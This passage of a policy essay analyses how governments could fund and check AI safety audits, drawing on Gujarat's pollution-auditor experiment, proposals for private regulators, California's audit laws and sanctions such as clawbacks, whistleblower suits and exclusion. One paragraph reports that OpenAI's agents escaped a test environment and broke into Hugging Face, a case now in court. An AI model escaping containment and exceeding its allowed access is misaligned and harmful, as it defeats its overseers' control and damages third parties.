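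A strict safety test can protect incumbents, even if nobody designed it to, because it takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. A $5 million assessment takes 10% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 million a year, and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The hospital scheme pays $10 for every $100 of sales, so the smaller developer would spend its entire $5 million payment on the assessment, and a developer with lower sales would receive less than the assessment costs. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that the EU's AI Act could add as much as 17% to the cost of developing an affected system.

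It makes more sense for the agency to ask small developers for less paperwork but the same level of safety. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt propose holding newer companies to looser safety standards so that more of them enter the market, but Bornstein and colleagues dismiss this as unrealistic. Looser standards are also hard to defend to patients, because a mistake harms them just as much when the company is small.

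Any concession based on size would also need a rule that counts affiliated companies together. Even an independent company with ten employees can sell a very capable model, perhaps one it has copied or downloaded. The amount of testing should therefore depend on what the model can do and how many people use it.

Publicly funded testing would spare developers the cost without lowering the standard, and the testers wouldn't depend on developers for their fees. Testing 20 developers at $5 million each would cost $100 million a year. But if tests are free, a developer can keep resubmitting a poor model until it passes by chance, or use the government's testers for its own quality control. Bornstein and colleagues suggest limiting the number of submissions if the regulator repeats their auction. An agency could similarly pay for one test a year per group of affiliated companies and charge for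 any others.

The agency could also test the model instead of the firm. If ten small developers build on the same downloadable model, they can share one $5 million assessment and pay $500,000 each. This creates two loopholes. A developer might only resell an incumbent's approved model, but the independence rules should exclude it. A developer might also change the model after the test, which is harder to police.

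The AI Act has a similar problem, because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on its provider's duties. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to avoid these duties by steering a model with written instructions instead of retraining it, even when the effect is the same. An agency should therefore check how much the model's answers have changed on a sample of questions, regardless of the method used. It would still need to visit each firm briefly, since no test of a model shows whether the company protects it from theft or reports accidents. If the sample and the visit cost $200,000, a developer with $50 million in revenue would pay $700,000 in total, or 1.4% of its revenue. That is still 140 times the incumbent's share, but a small company could probably afford it.

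## Who checks compliance and who pays the checkers

A safety test is only as reliable as the person who runs it. In most industries, a company chooses and pays its own auditor and can hire a different one next year. An auditor may therefore lose a customer by finding a serious fault, and may gain several by being known as lenient. It also makes more money by doing less work. Suppose Pell, the small developer in the earlier examples, pays $5 million for an audit that costs $4 million to do properly. The auditor earns $1 million if it does all the work and $3 million if it does half, and Pell probably prefers the less thorough audit too.

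### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to remove this conflict of interest comes from factory audits. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves.

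The old system had several safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Proper measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were presumably inventing numbers.

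The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
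- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard, many of them just below the legal limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, which would leave about 6%. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

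Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's work under the two systems. This suggests that the old system failed because of its incentives, not because it attracted unusually dishonest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Other evidence from the study suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent its readings. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would be valuable even with the checks. A government that copied only the cheapest change would therefore have little evidence that that change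 would work.

### From 473 factories to a few AI labs

An AI agency could easily assign auditors itself, instead of letting developers choose them, and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. Repeating a fifth of the assessments in full would raise the cost of testing 20 developers from $100 million to $120 million. In Gujarat, more than a quarter of the plants in the study submitted no audit in the first year. A reward scheme avoids this problem because a developer that submits no audit receives no reward.

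Repeat checks are harder in AI. Two engineers can sample the same pipe, but a developer may have replaced its model by the time the second auditor arrives. The agency would need to keep a copy of the version the first auditor tested. Repeating the same tests on that copy would expose an auditor that had skipped some of them, but not one that had chosen weak tests. The second team should also add a few tests of its own.

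The small number of auditors and customers is a bigger difference. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three organisations can audit a frontier model and one of them has ties to the developer, the agency has only two to choose from. Assigning one of them at random still helps because the developer can't pick its own auditor. The accuracy bonus would need more adjustment. With four auditors, the "least accurate quarter" is always one firm, even if all four did excellent work, so the agency should pay for meeting a fixed standard instead of for a high rank.

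Random assignment also doesn't prevent a developer from punishing an auditor in other ways, such as refusing to buy its other services or no longer hiring its staff. An auditor in Gujarat that annoyed one plant's owner could work for hundreds of other plants, but an auditor of frontier models might have six possible customers.

### Four designs for AI

People have proposed several ways for private organisations to check AI. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes requiring companies to buy supervision from private regulators. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed private certifiers whose customers would get some protection from lawsuits. California has passed a law on "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits with four levels of assurance.

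| Design | Who licenses the checker | Who pays | What access the checker gets | How a lax checker loses its licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The government | The company | Whatever the regulator requires, perhaps including automatic sampling | By failing a government audit of its results |
| Private certifiers | The government | Probably the developer | Whatever the certifier demands | The government revokes or doesn't renew it |
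| Verification organisations | A California state agency | Usually the developer, but not according to the result | Whatever the developer agrees to | The agency suspends or ends its status, for example over a conflict of interest |
| Frontier AI auditing | An accreditation programme | The developer for now | More at each level, from company documents to the inside of the model | An "auditor of auditors" revokes its accreditation |

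All four put somebody in charge of the checkers. None guarantees Gujarat's first two changes, although Brundage and colleagues call for standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### Paying private regulators

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments struggle to turn laws into technical rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry lets private companies make political choices. Under their scheme, the government would set an outcome, such as an acceptably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving it. A regulator of banks, for example, might build software that automatically samples their transactions. One regulator could hold licences in several countries.

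This should work best when the government can see the outcome for itself. If a regulator lets dangerous cars onto the road, the accident figures will eventually show it, but a regulator that overlooks a catastrophic flaw in an AI model could have a perfect record for years. Companies would also choose their own regulators, as Gujarat's plants did, so the government would have to supervise those regulators very well. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a regulator would supervise.

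*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to examine how the government should pay a private regulator so that it does its job. The regulator can be careful or careless. Being careful costs it 1 unit and, in the main example, gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A careless regulator saves the money and catches nobody. The AI companies can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide whether to be safe.

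The interesting companies are those that behave well only under a careful regulator. With a government payment of 1.2 units, a regulator that supervises such companies earns:

| How the government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A flat payment to every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| A payment that the regulator loses if it misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

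A flat payment gives regulators no reason to be careful, because a careless regulator receives the same money and spends less. Paying regulators for the violations they catch also fails, because a careful regulator deters companies from breaking the rules and so earns no bounty. Regulators then stop investing in oversight, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

The third method, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant" incentive, rewards the regulator for deterring violations. A careful regulator keeps its payment when its companies behave. A careless one loses the payment because its companies are unsafe and it doesn't notice. For a regulator to prefer being careful, the payment g must satisfy

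g > c/(1 − p²)

Here c is the extra cost of being careful, and p is the chance that a careless regulator still catches an unsafe company. If p is zero, the payment only has to exceed c. If a careless regulator has a 50% chance of catching each violation, the payment has to be at least a third higher than c.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus similarly avoided the problem with bounties, because an auditor could earn the full bonus by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

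The vigilant incentive depends on the government finding out when a regulator has missed something. In the model, it always does. If it discovered only a fifth of the failures, the same share as the readings that Gujarat's colleges repeated, a careless regulator would keep its payment four times out of five, and the payment would have to be more than five times the cost of being careful. The government could pay less if it also fined regulators for their mistakes. Either way, it needs its own experts, so private regulation saves less public effort than it appears to.

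Even with a perfectly informed government, not every regulator in the model becomes careful. If companies are unsafe no matter who supervises them, a careful regulator will miss some of them and lose money. In the main example, the payment would then have to be about 2.8 units instead of 1.2 to make carefulness worthwhile. Bova and colleagues warn that very generous payments lead to overregulation, which slows companies down even when the risk is low. Their simulations use 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than there are at the frontier, so the logic of the incentives is more useful than the exact figures.

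### Certificates that protect developers from lawsuits

Ball's proposal gives developers a different reason to accept private supervision. Developers who volunteer for certification would be protected from some lawsuits when customers misuse their models.

California considered a similar idea in a bill, SB 813. The first version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The attorney general would have approved the certifiers. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still have won by proving otherwise. That draft also required certifiers to renew their approval every three years.

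Legal protection makes a certificate more valuable to developers, which also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to them. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit. Full immunity would save it about $10 million a year on average, twice the price of a $5 million audit. Immunity also removes a second check on the developer, since lawsuits can uncover documents that an auditor never saw.

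The proposal is defensible because certification that brings no benefit may attract only developers that are already careful, and legal protection costs the government no money. If developers also lost this protection whenever their certifier lost its licence, they would have some reason to avoid a certifier whose licence might be revoked. But that depends on the government being willing to revoke the licence of a certifier with several powerful customers.

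California eventually dropped the legal protection. Under the final law, a court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The law also doesn't require any developer to have one.

### What the auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues focus on the quality of the audit. An auditor that sees only a company's public documents can confirm little more than that the documents exist. They propose four assurance levels:

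- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Level 3** requires auditors to take still less on trust, and isn't yet feasible.
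- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might examine the model's internals, training records and how the company divides its computing power among projects. They might also interview staff. To protect secrets, the company could limit access to sensitive documents to a few members of the audit team, who would read them at its offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

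The agency could use these levels to specify what its incentive scheme is buying. It might accept level 1 for hospital record-keeping software and demand level 2 from any developer that trains a frontier model. A determined developer could deceive an auditor at either level, so the agency shouldn't treat a certificate as proof of safety.

An audit can also go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. This rule would suit a subsidy, since Pell could keep its certificate after a minor update but would need a new check after replacing its model. Similar commercial services already exist. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one that combines an ordinary security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents.

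### California's laws and the White House accord

AB 1405, one of two related laws that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out AI audits that companies need to comply with state law. This rule might not cover audits done for a voluntary reward.

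The law's independence rules are fairly detailed:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as one.
- An auditor may not assess its own work, such as a safety control that it helped to design.
- Nobody may look for or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
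- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had an important role in the matter under audit.

The agency can remove an auditor that breaks these rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or object. The law also protects employees who report their own audit firm. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

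The companion law, the final version of SB 813, requires the same agency to decide by 2028 how it will choose and remove verification organisations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer may pay an organisation at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The organisation also must not depend on the developer or its affiliates for its operations or management. BSA, a software industry group, objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications. That criticism seems fair, although the agency may add more.

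Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers in July 2026, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported that law and both of California's.

Under the White House accord, the six companies promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The auditor will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and will report to an independent committee of the company's board. President Trump called the standards "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

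Desai, whose audit firm sells this kind of service, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, a month after they are due to hire their auditors, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. They could therefore sign audit contracts before anyone has settled what the auditor should measure.

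None of these arrangements has much in common with the system that worked in Gujarat:

| Gujarat's new system | AB 1405 | SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor | No | No | No |
| A central pool pays a fixed fee | No | No, but the fee can't depend on the result | No |
| A second team repeats some checks | No, but the agency can investigate complaints | No | No |
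| Accurate auditors earn more | No | No | No |
| The regulator receives the audit report | Not required | Not required | Not required |

California's rules look more like Gujarat's old system, under which auditors also needed qualifications and could be removed. SB 813's ban on payment by results blocks the crudest arrangement, but auditors still know that a satisfied client is more likely to rehire them. Large American audit firms may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, because they have valuable reputations and can face expensive lawsuits, unlike a small firm selling $200 reports, but they still have an incentive to please their clients.

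The federal government may yet add its own checks. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and enforce the law (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). If officials repeated a random share of the tests, the accord would gain one of Gujarat's four features.

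### Jobs, access and money

An auditor's staff may also hope to work for the companies they audit, which can usually pay them more. An early draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them only during the audit, so an auditor could finish a report and start work at the developer days later. A year's wait wouldn't remove the temptation, but it would make it harder to trade a favorable report for a job. Brundage and colleagues recommend such waiting periods for moves in both directions.

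People in AI policy already change jobs often. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, includes notes on where its contributors now work. One member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. These moves show how quickly an outside expert can become an insider, though neither person was auditing a lab and nothing in the notes suggests that either acted improperly.

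The proposals for auditing come from the same small group of people. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain work if audits became compulsory. Another works for Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of that bill. These ties are a reason to check the recommendations carefully, though it is hard to see who else would know enough to write them.

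Developers also have power over auditors because they control access to the models. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can strongly influence when an audit takes place, what it covers and what the auditor publishes. An auditor that publishes an embarrassing result might get less time with the next model, or none. An incentive scheme could fix much of this by paying only developers that give their assigned auditor access on standard terms and let the auditor report its findings directly to the agency.

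The agency could also limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one developer, but that is difficult in such a small market. An auditor that works only for the six companies that signed the accord must get at least a sixth of its income from one of them, so it could not meet a 15% limit. Paying auditors from a central pool is simpler, because no developer controls the money.

The agency also has to check for indirect ties. If Northgate, the cloud company that controls Pell, owned 40% of Pell's auditor, the auditor could be formally independent of Pell and still want to please Northgate. SB 813 mentions a developer's affiliates but doesn't define them, so an AI scheme should apply its own affiliation rule to auditors too.

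### Would strict rules leave too few auditors?

The main objection is that the people who best understand frontier models have mostly worked at frontier labs. An agency that excluded everyone with industry ties might be left with auditors who could read a safety policy but not judge whether a model was safe. This is why Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow quickly. Ziosi and her co-authors also conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

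The number of eligible auditors depends on how the agency writes its conflict-of-interest rule. Suppose 200 people are capable of auditing a frontier model, and 120 of them recently left one of six labs, 20 from each. A rule against anyone who recently worked at any lab leaves only 80 auditors. A rule that bars people only from auditing their own former employer leaves 180 for each lab. Former lab employees might still want their old employer's rivals to fail, especially if they own shares in the old employer, so they should have to sell those shares before auditing a rival.

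An agency can also combine technical evaluators with professional auditors, since neither group can do the whole job alone. Desai argues that evaluators understand how models behave, while auditors know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. A former lab researcher could run the technical tests, and someone with no industry ties could sign the report.

Better pay and guaranteed independence may also attract more auditors. Gujarat's new system offered nearly twice the average price plants reported paying under the old one, and in both years more auditors wanted to take part than it could use. But Gujarat already had certified auditors who knew how to take a water sample. Training someone to find a hidden flaw in a frontier model will take longer, so an AI scheme may have to start with fewer audits rather than weaker ones.

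## Repayment, fines and exclusion

An honest audit changes little if a developer that fails it can keep most of what it gained. To deter cheating, penalties must be large enough, and likely enough to be enforced, to outweigh the gain.

### When cheating stops paying

Call the wrongful gain G, and let p be the chance that the government catches the developer and collects. S is everything the developer then loses, including the money it has to pay back. A developer that cheats can expect to end up with G − pS, so cheating stops paying when

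p × S > G

Suppose a developer wrongly collects $200 million and has a 20% chance of getting caught. For the developer to lose money on average, the total sanction has to exceed $200 million ÷ 0.2, or $1 billion.

| What the developer must pay if caught | Total | Deters only if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|
| What it took | $200 million | 100%, so never |
| Twice what it took | $400 million | 50% |
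| Three times | $600 million | 33% |
| Five times | $1 billion | 20% |

A clawback that recovers only the original payment does little to deter cheating, because a firm that is caught loses only what it gained. Even triple repayment isn't enough at a 20% chance of detection, since the expected repayment is only 60% of the original payment.

That 20% is less pessimistic than it looks, because the government has to notice the violation, prove it and then collect the money. If the chances of success at each step are 50%, 60% and 70%, the overall chance is 21%. Delay also weakens the sanction. At an interest rate of 10%, a $1 billion penalty paid six years from now is worth about $560 million today.

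A government can raise the sanction or the chance of detection. Better detection is often the safer choice, because very large penalties also frighten honest developers. If an innocent company faces a 2% chance that an agency wrongly finds it in breach, a $1 billion penalty costs it $20 million on average, twice what Pell, the small developer in the earlier examples, earns from the scheme in a year. It makes sense to demand simple repayment for honest mistakes and reserve multiples of that amount for developers that knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that their claims were false.

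The formula also depends on a good estimate of p, which nobody has for AI because undetected violations leave no record. Random checks like those on British research claims are about the only way to estimate how many there are.

### Fines under existing AI laws

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law, up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, a California Legislature analysis shows.

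The EU's AI Act allows far larger fines for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Neither law governs a reward scheme, but we can apply their maximum fines to the $200 million example. Suppose the developer must repay the money and also pay the maximum fine for one violation.

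| Law and developer's annual revenue | Maximum fine | Total sanction | Deters if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, any revenue | $1 million | $201 million | 99.5% |
| EU, $1 billion | $30 million | $230 million | 87% |
| EU, $10 billion | $300 million | $500 million | 40% |
| EU, $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion | 12% |

A fine based on revenue can therefore deter a very large company that a fixed fine of $1 million can't. However, the EU figures are upper limits. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's top court can reduce them. SB 53 has another weakness. It penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework, so the easiest way for a developer to avoid the penalty is to promise very little in that framework.

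Prosecutors can also use older laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, but it could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled.

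The state's demand that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct could matter much more, but someone would have to calculate those profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

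Whether fines are a good idea also depends on how dangerous the work is. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which ignoring safety lets a developer work s times as fast but may cause a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the prize for winning is large, safe development is better for the group if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, but developers tend to choose it unprompted only if the chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). If ignoring safety lets a developer work 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%.

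Between the two thresholds, penalties that slowed down careless developers usually worked better than rewards that sped up careful ones. When the chance of disaster was below 33%, strong penalties could suppress risks that were worth taking, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is. But a disaster in their model hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt the public, penalties would be justified at a much lower chance of disaster.

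### Making sure there is money to recover

A penalty set at any multiple of the gain cannot deter a company that has no assets left to take. By the time Pell had to repay its $30 million, most of the money had gone to Northgate. An agency that starts planning for collection only after it finds a violation is usually too late to recover the money.

With staged payment, the agency holds back part of the money. If it paid Pell half of each year's $10 million at once and kept the other half for three years, it would still have $15 million when the violation was discovered. The delay also costs honest developers money, since $5 million that arrives three years late is worth about $3.8 million today at 10% interest.

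With a bond, Pell would pay an outside bonding company to guarantee repayment, as builders on American federal projects do for contracts above $150,000. A $30 million bond would cost Pell $600,000 a year at a 2% annual fee. The bonding company would lose money if Pell cheated, so it would have its own reason to check Pell's conduct. It might also refuse to cover a young company unless Northgate backed the bond, which would tie Pell even more closely to the incumbent.

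The more important gap is that Northgate, as a shareholder, owes nothing for Pell's debts. The agency would therefore need a signed guarantee from Northgate before it paid anything. It could require the same of every incumbent that both holds shares in a qualifying developer and sells to that developer. A supplier with no stake would reasonably refuse to guarantee the safety of a customer's product.

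### Fronts in small-business contracting

The United States reserves some federal contracts for small firms, and firms' attempts to win them by posing as small have tested almost every enforcement tool. Bidders generally certify their own size. A losing bidder can challenge the winner within five business days of learning who won, but must give specific facts. The Small Business Administration (SBA) then applies the control test described earlier. It aims to decide within 15 business days, and the buying agency normally delays the contract until then.

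These challenges cost the government little and use knowledge that officials lack, since rivals often know whose staff do the work. But five days is a short time to expose a secret agreement, and a rival may have seen only the public part of the arrangement. In an AI scheme, Northgate could also challenge every independent developer just to slow them down. The agency should therefore demand evidence at the start and let a developer keep selling while it investigates.

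Audits suggest that self-certification and challenges miss a good deal of abuse. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described ten firms that had obtained about $100 million in contracts through fraud or abuse of a programme for disabled veterans. Some passed the work to large companies, including multinationals. A year later it found 14 ineligible firms with $325 million of contracts under the 8(a) programme, which is for small firms with socially and economically disadvantaged owners. The auditors picked these cases for investigation, so the findings show that fronts exist but not how common they are.

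The case of Paragon Systems shows how a front can work. Paragon guards federal buildings and belongs to Securitas, a Swedish company with more than 350,000 employees, according to the whistleblower's law firm, Phillips & Cohen. In November 2024 it agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims that it had controlled several supposedly small businesses. The Justice Department's *Paragon Systems Agrees to Pay $52M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* gives the government's account:

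- Paragon executives recruited female relatives and friends as figurehead owners.
- These companies won contracts reserved for small firms, including those owned by women or disabled veterans, and passed nearly all the work to Paragon.
- The companies made more than 300 secret payments to the executives, worth over $11 million in total, and disguised them as consulting fees.

The settlement resolved allegations only, and no court found Paragon liable. One of the alleged fronts and its owner settled for about $1.6 million, an amount based on what they could afford. As with Pell, the large company held most of the recoverable money.

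A company may also keep claiming small-business benefits after it stops being small. The private equity firm Tower Arch Capital bought the predecessor of Pavion, a security company, in 2016. The Justice Department alleged that Pavion and its subsidiaries then won 117 small-business contracts from twenty agencies while falsely certifying that they were small. Pavion reported itself in August 2023 and settled that November for $1.75 million, about $15,000 per contract. Lower penalties for companies that report themselves are sensible because they raise the chance that violations come to light. But if the discount is too generous, a company can collect contracts for years and wait to report itself until a prospective acquirer's lawyers start asking questions.

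### Paying insiders to report

Paragon's case began when a whistleblower, Todd Pattison, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money. The Justice Department can take over such a suit, as it did here. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, and the whistleblower generally receives 15% to 30% of the recovery. Pattison received more than $9 million of the $52 million.

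This tool strengthens deterrence by tripling the sanction and giving insiders a reason to come forward, which raises the chance of detection. A lab's own engineers are more likely than a visiting auditor to know that someone tampered with a safety test. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, and settlements and judgments came to more than $6.8 billion, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*. Whistleblower suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026). The total somewhat overstates the law's results because it includes large judgments still under appeal, one of them for $1.6 billion, as the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes.

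Safety claims could fit the False Claims Act fairly well. A developer that falsely certifies its safety tests to get a federal payment is in a similar position to a contractor that falsely certifies its computer security. Settlements over cybersecurity fraud came to more than $52 million in fiscal year 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

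The law excludes tax claims, so it would not cover a lab that relabelled spending to get the tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The tax authority has its own whistleblower rewards, but a whistleblower can't sue a company on the tax authority's behalf. The law also protects only the government's money, and a hospital that has to buy from Pell may be spending its own. Congress could close both gaps by writing a reward for whistleblowers into the scheme.

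The agency might need to pay whistleblowers out of its own recoveries anyway, because courts could still rule that private citizens can't sue for the government. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected one constitutional challenge to such suits but sent others back to the lower court, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that similar cases are pending in two other appeals courts.

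In 2010, Congress created a legal presumption that if a firm wilfully misrepresents its size, the government has lost everything it paid under the contract. This applies even if a front company guarded the building perfectly well. An AI scheme should include the same presumption, because otherwise Pell could argue that hospitals received working software and nobody lost anything.

Personal certification targets executives, who may care less about a fine that shareholders pay. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives of listed American companies must certify their accounts, and one who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. But prosecutors must prove what the executive knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, although five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. An AI agency should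 therefore ask executives to certify specific facts, such as every loan from an incumbent and every test the model failed. Proving that a list was incomplete is much easier than proving that an executive never believed a model was safe.

### The crackdown of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 SBA began the first full audit of the 8(a) programme in its nearly 50-year history. SBA's *News release 26-12* (2025) says that it acted after investigators uncovered a $550 million fraud and bribery scheme involving a federal contracting officer and two 8(a) contractors. Legal 500's *SBA Refers 689 Former 8(a) Contractors To GSA For Fraud Audits* (2026) describes what followed:

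| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | SBA orders about 4,300 firms to hand over three years of records |
| January 2026 | It suspends 1,091 firms that failed to do so |
| February 2026 | It moves to expel 154 firms whose owners it considers too wealthy |
| March 2026 | It moves to expel another 628 for not supplying records |
| October 2026 | It sends 689 expelled firms to another agency, which will audit their contracts, worth up to $5.5 billion |

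Withholding a benefit until a firm produces its records is a powerful tool because the agency doesn't have to prove fraud first. SBA used it to stop 1,091 firms from winning new 8(a) contracts. The main criticism is that many of the suspensions appear to have been automatic, without any finding of fraud or ineligibility (National Law Review, *SBA’s Mass Suspension of 8(a) Contractors Raises Questions About Due Process*). ATI Government Solutions has sued over a separate suspension that it says rested on a misleadingly edited video (Kovar, 2026, *Solution Provider Accuses SBA, Administrator Kelly Loeffler, Of ‘Brazen Abuse’*).

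So far, the crackdown is weak evidence of how many firms were fronts. A small company may miss a January deadline because it is hiding something or has no compliance staff, while a large incumbent's affiliate would probably have its documents ready. An AI agency could ask for the same records every year, so that a missing document would be stronger evidence that a firm was hiding something. The contract audits may eventually show who actually did the work.

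### Suppliers the government can't do without

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) suspended a quarter of the firms in its 8(a) programme within weeks, but a government would find it much harder to exclude a company that runs its cloud computing. Bass, Berry & Sims' *SBA Suspends Over 1,000 8(a) Participants After Program-Wide Audit Data Request* (2026) notes that even these suspensions typically didn't release firms from their existing 8(a) contracts.

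A threat of exclusion deters only as far as a company believes it. Return to the $200 million gain and the 20% chance of detection. Triple repayment costs $600 million, which leaves a gap of $400 million. Exclusion from government work would cost the company $2 billion in future profits. If q is the chance that the government would go through with it, deterrence requires

$600 million + (q × $2 billion) > $1 billion

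So q has to be above 20%. An incumbent that supplies most of a country's hospitals may well put it lower.

In 2003 the US Air Force showed that exclusion can work while there is another supplier. After finding that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of documents from its rival Lockheed Martin during a competition to launch military satellites, it moved launches worth about $1 billion to Lockheed and suspended three Boeing units for 20 months, though it made exceptions when it needed Boeing's rockets. In 2006 the two companies merged their government launch businesses, and for years afterwards the Air Force had almost no other supplier.

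A smaller punishment may deter more because the incumbent is more likely to believe the government will impose it. If a six-month ban on new sales would cost the incumbent $500 million, and the government would certainly impose it, the total sanction in the example comes to $1.1 billion, which is enough to deter. The government also has to apply the ban to affiliates, or the incumbent will bid through one of them. Any ban is more credible if the government has already paid for a second supplier and for software connections that work with both suppliers.

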